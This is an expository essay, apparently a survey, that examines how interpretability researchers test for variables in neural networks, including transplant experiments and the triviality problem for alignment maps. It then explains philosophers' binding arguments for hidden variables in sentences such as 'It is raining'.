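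The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network had begun to answer with the number on the first line or, sometimes, the second. This often worked because the researchers' procedure favoured long chains, which tend to start early in a program. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually passed 99.9% on programs not in the training data.

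To find out how the final network does this, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different number at the start of the chain. They copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. In the example, information about the 8 moves to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and then to the z in the question. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carry it along the chain, and heads in layer 11 carry it to the output. One head is used in both the second and third steps, which suggests the network represents different steps in a similar way.

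Wu and colleagues also found separate directions for digits and for names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had it in 87%. The network thus represents the name and the value separately, as an ordinary program does.

The mechanism has two irregularities that would be unexpected in an ordinary program. When the answer is on the first line of the program, the network often still uses its early shortcut, sending the number straight to the end in the first layers. The general mechanism developed alongside this shortcut and overrides it only when necessary. In four-step chains, the researchers could not trace the number past the second step, although the network answers these correctly too, so their account of the longest chains is incomplete.

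The network can evidently combine its names and values freely, but there are only 260 ways to pair a letter with a digit, and each pairing would have occurred thousands of times in the 450,000 training programs. The test programs were new arrangements of these familiar assignments, so the experiment does not show what the network would do with a digit it had never had to copy.

### Tags and pointers in language models

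Language models must bind names to values in ordinary text as well. Given "Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam", a model can answer a question about what Pete loves. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same tag, called a binding ID. The activations for "Ann" encode Ann and tag 1, those for "pie" encode pie and tag 1, and "Pete" and "jam" share tag 2. To answer the question about Pete, the model retrieves the food with Pete's tag.

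This hypothesis predicts that the tag will move with the activations. If the activations for "pie" and "jam" swap positions, the model should still connect Ann with pie, and Feng and Steinhardt report that it does. Swapping only the tags on the foods should make the model swap its answers. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families. A tag has no meaning apart from its match with another tag, so a search for directions that correspond to recognisable concepts could easily miss it, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out.

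Later researchers found that the tags largely encode order, such as "the second pair". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that order is not enough in longer lists. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that different retrieval methods would give different answers.

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
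| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

The model should answer "jam" if the transplanted state means "the second clause", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie". With 20 clauses, Gemma-2 2B relied almost entirely on order for the first and last clauses, but order accounted for only about 20% of its answers for the middle clauses, where the signal for order spread over neighbouring clauses and the model relied more on the other two methods.

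To distinguish the direct pointer from the answer itself, the researchers used a source whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. The model did not answer "cod" after a transplant at the usual layer, but it did after a transplant one layer later. The state at the earlier layer therefore seems to encode where to look for the answer, and the pointer fails if the word isn't there.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in one causal model and compared its predicted probabilities with Gemma's, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The combined model scored 0.95 on average. A causal model that used order alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. The same mixture of methods appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

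Two other papers extend the idea of tags. A person in a text may have several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that Llama and Qwen models arrange such attributes in a grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. Disturbing the hidden state within this grid sharply reduced the models' accuracy, while disturbing it in random directions had little effect. A variable should also be able to change its value. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identified a small group of attention heads that update a binding when the text reports a change.

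Models can give new values to new names, but only to a limited number at a time, so these bindings are less dependable than a computer's memory. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave small open models lists of pairs and measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its one-pair level to chance. The number was three to six for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and 24, the most the test allowed, for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

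### What month is six months after August?

If a network operates on a variable, the operation should also work on values that come from different tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a case in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six places round it.

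Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search, separately for each task, to find directions for the month or number in the question, the amount to add, and the result. In every task, including plain addition, the model combined the starting value and the amount to add in layer 18. They then copied results from one task to another. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce February. This worked about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly without the intervention. It also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy on all three tasks.

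Transplants in the opposite direction show that the model has not yet wrapped the sum around the 12-month cycle. When the researchers copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers when transplanted. Overall, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

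This is stronger evidence for a shared variable than a high IIA on one task, because the researchers fitted the directions to each task separately, not to make transplants between tasks succeed. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of layer 18, that do much of the adding in all the tasks. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

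The evidence comes from a single model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it converts a sum into a month. Its errors often occur in that conversion. For example, the model gives the wrong month for twenty months after October, but a transplant into an addition problem often yields 30, the correct sum. Across the month questions the model got wrong, the transplant yielded the correct sum 63% of the time.

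### Renaming

The choice of name should matter as little as the choice of value. In the program b = 8, q = b, z = q, a programmer can replace q with m in both places and z will still be 8. If only one q is replaced, z no longer gets its value from b. Consistently renaming a bound variable in logic also leaves the meaning of a formula unchanged. A network that treats a name purely as a name should therefore give equivalent results after consistent renaming.

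Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, used this principle to criticise COGS, a benchmark in which networks translate sentences into logical formulas. COGS names each variable after the position of a word, counting from zero. In "A cat rolled Lina" the cat is x_1, and in "Lina rolled a cat" it is x_3. A network gets credit only for reproducing the exact formula, so it can fail for naming a variable differently even if the meaning is right.

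The revised benchmark replaces the positions with random numbers and accepts any consistent renaming. If the expected formula is "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" is also correct, but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" is wrong because the numbers no longer mark the sturdy thing as the table. Recurrent networks and transformers both did much worse with random names than with names based on position, even though the scoring was more generous. Some of their earlier success therefore depended on a regularity in the names that has nothing to do with meaning.

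The original names had also made some tasks harder. COGS tests networks on sentences with more levels of nesting than any in training, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". These sentences are longer, so their formulas contain higher-numbered names. If 47 is the highest number in training, the network's vector for 48 is still random when the test begins, which is Marcus's problem of the untrained unit in a new place. Wu, Manning and Potts joined existing training examples, which gave the networks practice with higher numbers and longer sequences but not with deeper nesting. The networks then handled deeper nesting far better than any previously published system.

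### When generalisation succeeds or fails

Success with new combinations of familiar names and values rules out a table of memorised cases. It does not by itself show that the network has a variable, since Li and Webb's networks with 100 tokens succeeded before the role intervention worked on them. Researchers also need an intervention to show that the network keeps the value separate from the particular case. Success with values that the network has never had to produce would be better evidence that it works the same way whatever value the variable holds. Even then, it matters whether the network learned to work this way or its designers built it in, as in Gasser and Colunga's case.

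If a network fails with a new value, its operation does not extend to the whole domain, which is enough to reject the claim that it generalises freely. The failure is much weaker evidence that the network has no variable. The vector for the new name may be untrained, or the network may compute the right value and then lose it at a later step, as Llama does with large numbers of months. A variable may also work only within a limited range, as the graded counts in recurrent networks suggest. Before concluding that the variable is missing, a researcher should train the network on the new symbols in another task, then test by transplant whether the hidden state already holds the right value.

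## Could any variable be found in any network?

The result of a transplant also depends on the alignment map, the invertible function that re-describes the hidden state before the researcher swaps anything. If the map is flexible enough, the transplant can succeed for almost any hypothesis. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program.

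An early answer was that a system runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the system moves to the right state whenever the program does. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything passes this test. Suppose a rock warms through six different temperatures while the Up-Down program processes a sequence with two Ds. The program's Count goes 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0. If "Count is 0" means the rock is at its first or sixth temperature, "Count is 1" means the second or fifth, and "Count is 2" means the third or fourth, the rock goes through the right values in the right order. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because they make the claim that a system runs a program trivially true.

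David Chalmers replied that the mapping must preserve causal relations as well as the order of states. On this view, each component of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this test because it has no separate part for Count that someone could change to alter the states that follow.

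Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement exact by requiring matched interventions on an algorithm and a network to have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition is still too easy to meet if any invertible function may serve as the alignment map. Geiger and colleagues consider this a stronger triviality argument than the old ones because the mapping now also passes the causal test.

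### A map that contains the answers

The theorem concerns any algorithm that gives the same ordinary answers as the network. It states that some alignment map makes the two agree on every interchange intervention, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, as standard transformers almost always do.
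- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network judges whether two binary inputs are equal. The hypothesised algorithm copies the first input into a single variable, V, and then compares V with the second input. Each of the four possible input pairs produces its own hidden state, and the researcher can choose new coordinates for these states. In the following choice, either coordinate alone identifies the input pair.

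| Input | New coordinates |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (4, 4) |

The researcher assigns the first coordinate to V. If the base input is 0, 0 and the source input is 1, 0, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (3, 1), which no input produces. The 3 means that V is now 1, and the 1 means that the second input is still 0, so the algorithm's answer is "different". The map only has to translate (3, 1) back into some unused hidden state from which the network answers "different". There are 12 mixed pairs like this one, and the researcher can find an unused state for each.

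The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. An unused hidden state is always available, because the inputs and their mixtures are countable, while uncountably many hidden states lead to any given output. The map in effect contains a table of the algorithm's answers, so the IIA (interchange intervention accuracy) is 100% no matter how the network compares its inputs.

Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees only that the map exists. Experiments must determine whether anyone could learn one from examples and whether it would then work on new inputs.

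### High scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) with a small reversible neural network, which gave them a non-linear map in place of the usual rotation. They first used it on a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, trained to compare two pairs of objects. With a rotation, the IIA for the two equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept them. With the non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location.

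They then tried an untrained network with random weights. The best of five non-linear maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, on a task with only two possible answers.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a known algorithm. The task was to say whether $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, or $x_3 = x_4$ and $x_5 = x_6$. One algorithm computes the two halves of that condition separately. A second computes whether $x_3 = x_4$ and whether at least one of the other pairs is equal. They trained the network to carry the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. With a rotation at that layer, the IIA was about perfect for the first algorithm and around 75% for the second. With a non-linear map, it was nearly perfect for both. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, the rotation again gave a higher IIA for the algorithm the network was trained on,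 and the non-linear map again fitted both.

The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached a perfect IIA on all four before the models had been trained. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

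That last result seems to be a reason to trust rotations. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they cannot justify it formally. The rotations' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task itself.

Two further results show that flexible maps have limits in practice. One algorithm for comparing the pairs had a variable that copied the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of map. The non-linear map could not get above 55% on the 1.28 million transplants it was trained on, though it scored over 99% when trained and scored on only 1,000, presumably by memorising them. The theorem's map exists, but the reversible network used to learn it was too small to express it for a large set of inputs.

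The other result was that the non-linear map failed on the untrained Pythia model when the test sentences contained only names that the map had not been trained on. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names, so its earlier perfect score was little evidence of a general variable for who gave what to whom.

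### More than one perfect explanation

Trouble can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many perfect explanations of the same network by matching variables directly to sets of neurons. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

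The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every way of matching the intermediate gates of two candidate algorithms with sets of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits (parts of the network that do the task on their own) and then interpreting the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

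As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless, since a variable that passes through two layers has two correct locations, and a network with redundant parts may hold two copies of it. The more troubling case is that two different algorithms can both score perfectly, because they imply that the network computes different intermediate quantities. The counting networks that fit both the Up-Down and Up-Up programs under a linear map present the same problem.

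Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if each explanation lets us predict and control the network. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network has a particular variable, since one of two equally good explanations may include it and the other may not. Méloux and colleagues also accept that their networks are tiny and that the problem may be less severe in large models trained on varied data, though they think someone would have to show this.

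### The subspace illusion

Rotations can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this happens. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), it requires two directions in the hidden state. Hidden states differ along the first direction, but later layers do not use the difference. The states do not normally differ along the second, dormant direction, but a change there would affect the output. A transplant along a diagonal between the two can carry a difference from the first direction into the second.

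A network that only has to output its input $x$ could have three units, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$. A researcher copies the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from a run on another input and leaves the difference $h_1 - h_2$ unchanged.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $x = 3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
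| Source, $x = 7$ | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Base, with $h_1 + h_2$ from the source | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The transplant works for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. Yet the first two units play no part in the network's normal operation, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0.

According to *Parasite Features*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers don't use. For example, suppose a network writes a count equally into two units, and the next layer reads only the second. The count varies along the diagonal, so a transplant along it changes both units, but still acts through the network's normal route. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu, Geiger and colleagues also pointed out that a direction found by DAS remains useful for predicting and controlling the network.

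The reply shows that an unused component is not by itself a sign of error, but does not make the three-unit transplant a good guide to how that network works. Setting both transplanted units to 0 would leave the three-unit network's ordinary answers unchanged, whereas setting the two units that hold the count to 0 would destroy the count. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is mainly about goals. The transplant in the table is a success for a researcher who wants to control the output, but a failure for one who wants to know how $x$ normally reaches it.

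### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a related error in which both directions may be active in normal use. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender, so "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". No competent language model uses an algorithm that picks "is" for a masculine subject and "are" for a feminine one, but a transplant can make a model appear to.

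Suppose one direction in a model controls the verb. Negative values lead to "is", positive values lead to "are", and singular subjects give a value of −0.5. Somebody then adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the model's outputs. The researcher copies the sum of these two coordinates and leaves their difference alone, as in the earlier example that isolated a count spread over two neurons.

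| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base, with the sum from the source | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The subject's gender now seems to control the verb because the alignment map joins a direction that separates the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper calls this a parasite feature. Real models have many directions that separate inputs in ways a given task does not use, even though nobody adds idle neurons to them.

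The paper also proves when an invertible linear map can create such a link. There must be a discriminative direction, along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ away. There must be a steering direction, along which any value beyond $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ on either side settles the output. The two must not be parallel, and the groups must be compact enough to satisfy

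$\dfrac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \dfrac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest distance between a natural state and zero, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between a natural state and a steering threshold.

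The map multiplies the difference between source and base by some factor $k$ and adds the result along the steering direction. The inequality comes from two requirements on this shift. If the inputs belong to different groups, the shift is at least $2k\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and it must exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ to move any state to the other side. If they belong to the same group, the shift is at most $k\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, and it must stay below $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ so that the output does not change. A suitable $k$ exists only if the inequality holds. A rotation cannot scale a difference, so the analogous theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions.

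The researchers looked for parasite features in two real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotated the whole hidden state and then applied an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, such a map gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number on sentences not used to train the map. Rotations alone had some effect but did not work consistently.

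To see how the map worked, they moved hidden states to many points in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the verb changed only along the other. In ordinary number agreement, however, each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces the matching verb.

The second case, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, is more worrying because other researchers had seriously proposed it as a variable. The *MIB* benchmark had found no convincing evidence for it. Transplanting a carry variable should change the answer by 10. In Llama-3.1 8B, transplants with a rotation could not do this, but transplants with the slightly more flexible map could. The plane showed the same crossed pattern as the gender example. Deleting it from the hidden state reduced the model's accuracy at addition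 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left accuracy at about 99.1%. The researchers could also link the signal for carrying to changes in the answer other than 10, which would be unexpected if the carry variable were real.

These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. It may have a non-linear form, and language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The paper also lacks a formal definition of "causally unrelated". It relies on either of two signs: the concepts have no connection in the training data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary between the outputs. The first sign is enough for gender and verb number. But a carried 1 and the tens digit are connected, so the evidence against a carry variable comes from the geometry and the deletion.

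### Mixing within a variable and between variables

Non-linearity is not harmful in itself. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. They proved that two ways of re-describing the whole representation are always safe: applying any invertible function within a block, however non-linear, and moving coordinates to new positions, provided the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to which concept.

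Changing the coordinates within a block doesn't alter the effect of an intervention, because the intervention replaces the whole block. Swapping the block in its new coordinates and then converting back has the same effect as swapping the original block. Mixing coordinates across blocks, however, can make setting one variable depend on the value of another. Suppose two separate binary variables are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the new coordinates are $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ (their XOR) and $y_2 = x_2$. To set $x_1$ to 0, the researcher must now set $y_1$ to the current value of $y_2$.

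Zaghw and colleagues proved that any change other than the two safe kinds breaks at least one possible matching between concepts and blocks, although it may leave a particular matching intact. In a small experiment with artificial data, they transferred interventions between representations learned by separate networks, and the interventions still had approximately the intended effects. Their theorem assumes that the blocks already match the concepts, so researchers can't use it to check whether the first match was genuine.

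Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much mixing can hide. In a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs, one part, $D_1$, is 1 if the first pair is equal. Another part, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$, so changing $D_1$ has no effect on the output. But if a researcher defines $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, the circuit passes every test for the algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

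For instance, if all four inputs are equal, then $D_1$, $D_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are all 1. To set $B_1$ to 0 without changing $B_2$, the researcher has to set both $D_1$ and $D_2$ to 0. The output becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts, but this is because the researcher worked out the new $D_2$ by comparing $B_1$ with $B_2$, a comparison the circuit never makes. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of this, since each of its coordinates carries information about the entire hidden state.

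### Which maps should count?

A later layer can easily read a quantity that lies along a fixed direction, which is some reason to respond by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations. But a researcher who allows only rotations would miss variables that networks store in other forms. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position, so no fixed set of directions isolates one position. The same argument arose over how powerful probes should be, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled it. *Parasite Features* also shows that a linear map can still join unrelated directions.

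Comparing the result with the result from an untrained network, as is done with probes, would expose the non-linear maps that fitted untrained Pythia models. It might not expose a parasite feature, because training may produce both of the directions that the map combines.

Testing the map on new inputs is more demanding, but how demanding depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. The map for the untrained Pythia model failed on new names. But the map that linked gender to verb number worked on sentences it had not been trained on, so new sentences of the same kind are too weak a test. The transplants between addition and questions about months were a better test because the researchers had fitted the directions separately for each task.

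Geiger and colleagues conclude more generally that a match between interventions need not explain the network's behaviour. They still count any match, even one that needs a complicated map, as a minimal kind of implementation, because it gives a researcher control over the network. They argue that it would be hard to ask for more than a successful match if we cared about only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, want to know how it will behave after further training, and study tasks that rarely have exact boundaries. A good explanation should therefore predict behaviour outside the cases they used to find it.

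Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the supposed variable for "same" covered only faces or did not exist. For a network, such a prediction can succeed only if the new inputs affect the proposed variable in the right way without the researcher's help. A map unrelated to how the network itself works gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025) found some support for the idea in language models, where variables located with linear maps helped predict the models' behavior on altered versions of a task.

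Under this standard, the choice of map depends partly on what we want to predict, so researchers with different interests might accept different maps for the same network. Some philosophers would prefer a fixed rule, such as requiring the parts to be natural or requiring an independent theory of what they represent. Geiger and colleagues reply that manipulation and control alone cannot justify such a rule. A map can still fail their standard, because its predictions can turn out false even though researchers choose what to predict. To test the carry variable in Llama this way, a researcher could keep the map fixed and try it on three-digit sums, or on sums written out in words.

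## How do linguists argue for variables that are not pronounced?

Linguists test for an unpronounced variable by changing the sentence, for example by adding a quantifier or moving a phrase, and asking which interpretations speakers still get. They can't change the sentence's logical form directly, whereas a researcher who suspects that a network has a count variable can overwrite part of the hidden state and see what the network does.

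Hearers understand "It is raining" as being about a particular place, even though no word in the sentence refers to one. Similarly, someone who says "Every bottle is empty" is usually talking about a few bottles, but no word identifies which ones.

### A variable or an addition?

If logical form contains an unpronounced variable for the place, "It is raining" has a structure like $\text{rain}(t, l)$, where $t$ is a time and $l$ is a place. Context gives $l$ a value, much as it gives a value to "she" in "She is late".

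If logical form contains no such variable, the place is an unarticulated constituent, meaning a part of what the speaker said that corresponds to nothing in the sentence. Accounts of this kind differ over what supplies the place. Stanley, in *Language in Context* (2007), considers a rule on which "It is raining" is true if it is raining at the relevant time in the place that is salient in the context. Here the rule supplies the place, though no part of the sentence stands for it. On other accounts, the hearer adds the missing part through general reasoning. In an example from Elbourne's "The Argument from Binding" (2008), John comes home noisily while guests are staying, and Mary tells him, "Everyone is asleep!" On a pragmatic account, John reasons from the thought that everyone is asleep to the thought that all the guests are asleep, which has a part that the sentence lacks.

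If somebody in Palo Alto says "It is raining", context may give a variable the value Palo Alto, or hearers may add Palo Alto themselves. The place depends on the context under both explanations, so collecting more remarks of this kind wouldn't show which one is right.

Some sentences show where the addition applies. An experimenter in a sleep study might report, "Everyone is asleep and is being monitored by a research assistant." If the whole sentence concerned only a part of the world in which everyone is asleep, that part could not include the assistant, who is awake. The restriction therefore has to apply to "everyone", not to the whole sentence. But hearers could add the restriction to "everyone" in thought, so this example too is compatible with both explanations.

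### The binding argument

In his binding argument, Stanley embeds a sentence about rain in a larger sentence with a quantifier, as in "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains." Suppose a speaker in Palo Alto says this about a trip on which John smoked three times.

| John's location | Rain where John was? | Rain in Palo Alto? |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | yes | no |
| Boston | yes | yes |
| Hamburg | yes | no |

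On its natural reading, the sentence is true of this trip. But the speaker says it once, in one context, so a rule that takes the place from the context supplies a single place for all three cigarettes. If that place is Palo Alto, the rule makes the sentence false. Choosing another city wouldn't help, because the natural reading doesn't require rain in the same city each time.

In *The use of the Binding Argument in the debate about location*, Zeman explains how to argue from this observation to a hidden variable, building on a version by the philosopher François Recanati. In outline, the argument is as follows.

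1. In the larger sentence, the place of the rain varies with the occasions that "every time" introduces.
2. A quantifier can bind something only if logical form contains a variable for it to bind.
3. The logical form of the larger sentence therefore contains a variable for the place of the rain.
4. The part about rain has the same logical form there as it has when somebody utters it alone.
5. "It is raining" therefore contains a variable for place.

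Step 2 depends on the assumption that semantic binding within a clause always involves syntactic binding, which Stanley calls the Binding Assumption. A quantifier semantically binds an expression if the expression's interpretation depends systematically on the values the quantifier introduces. It syntactically binds the expression if the expression is or contains a variable that the grammar links to the quantifier, and the two are in the right structural positions. Without the Binding Assumption, the reading about John's cigarettes is a fact about the sentence's meaning and implies nothing about its structure.

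The Binding Assumption is plausible because in some sentences the quantifier binds a word that is pronounced. In "Every boy loves his mother", the mother varies from boy to boy, and "every boy" binds the word "his". The assumption extends this pattern to sentences with no such word. It is a hypothesis about grammar, and some linguists and philosophers reject it.

A word can also depend on context without being bindable. The word "I" depends on context, but a quantifier can't bind it. "Every guest said that I was late" never means that each guest admitted to being late. A bound reading therefore shows that the place of the rain behaves like the value of "his" rather than the value of "I".

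Step 4 is easy to overlook, but Zeman points out that the first three steps concern only the larger sentence. "It rains" may have a variable only when a quantifier needs one. Recanati uses the term "binding fallacy" for concluding, without a further premise, that the simple sentence also has a variable.

Even if all five steps are sound, the variable need not range over places. Stanley suggests two structures. In one, "rain" has a variable for time and another for place, and "every time" binds both. In the other, it has a single variable for an event or situation. "Every time" would then range over situations in which John lights a cigarette, each of which would have its own place. Step 5 as stated holds only for the first structure, but the natural reading of the sentence fits both.

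### Which bottles, and which questions?

In a chapter of the same book, Stanley and Szabó extend the argument to quantifier domain restriction, the way context limits what a quantifier ranges over. In their example, Lisa has just bought some bottles for Max. He asks whether they need emptying, and she replies, "Every bottle is empty." She means every bottle she has just bought.

Lisa's sentence might contain the unpronounced words "I just bought". Sentences can leave out words. For example, after "Sam plays chess on Sundays", "Max does too" can only mean that Max plays chess on Sundays. But Stanley and Szabó object that nothing in Lisa's situation determines whether the missing words are "I just bought", "that you are looking for" or "I bought at the store", which would all pick out the same bottles.

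Lisa's sentence might instead express a false claim about every bottle in the universe, with Max working out what she meant. This account is reasonable for some remarks. A mother may tell a child with a small cut, "You are not going to die," when she means only that the child won't die from the cut.

Stanley and Szabó prefer a hidden variable for the same reason as in the rain example. "Every student answered every question" can naturally mean that each student answered every question on their own exam. If Ann's exam has questions 1 to 3 and Bob's has questions 4 to 6, the sentence can be true even though Ann never saw question 4. The range of "every question" therefore changes with the student.

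To produce this reading, they attach two indices to the noun, a function $f$ and an individual $i$. The noun then applies only to things that are questions and also have the property $f(i)$:

$\{x : x \text{ is a question}\} \cap \{x : x \text{ has the property } f(i)\}$

Context supplies $f$, which here maps each student to the property of being on that student's exam. "Every student" binds $i$. When $i$ is Ann, the set contains questions 1 to 3, and when $i$ is Bob, it contains questions 4 to 6. A single variable for a property would not be enough, because "every student" ranges over students, not properties. In Lisa's sentence nothing binds $i$, so context must supply both $f$ and $i$. For example, $i$ could be Lisa and $f(i)$ the property of being something Lisa just bought. An earlier proposal by Kai von Fintel attaches the indices to "every" instead of the noun.

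Stanley and Szabó argue that sentences like these are much harder to explain if the restriction comes after the literal meaning. A pedant can answer Lisa, "Strictly speaking, that's false, because there are full bottles in other houses." But it makes no sense to object to "In most of John's classes, he fails exactly three Frenchmen" by saying that, strictly speaking, John has failed many more than three. The unrestricted claim that the pragmatic account starts from doesn't seem to be available.

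In that example, however, the phrase "In most of John's classes" might restrict which Frenchmen are meant by itself, with no hidden variable in the rest of the sentence. *Seminar on Context-Sensitivity*, a teaching handout, lists a very similar sentence among the bad arguments for hidden variables and compares it with "In Topics in 'Pataphysics, John failed exactly three Frenchmen", where the phrase that names the course can provide the restriction by itself. Stanley and Szabó anticipate a reply of this kind and point to "Whatever John does, most of the class falls asleep", which has no such phrase. The sentence about students and questions also avoids the problem, so the case for restricted quantifiers should rest on examples like these two.

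### Partee's "local" and "enemy"

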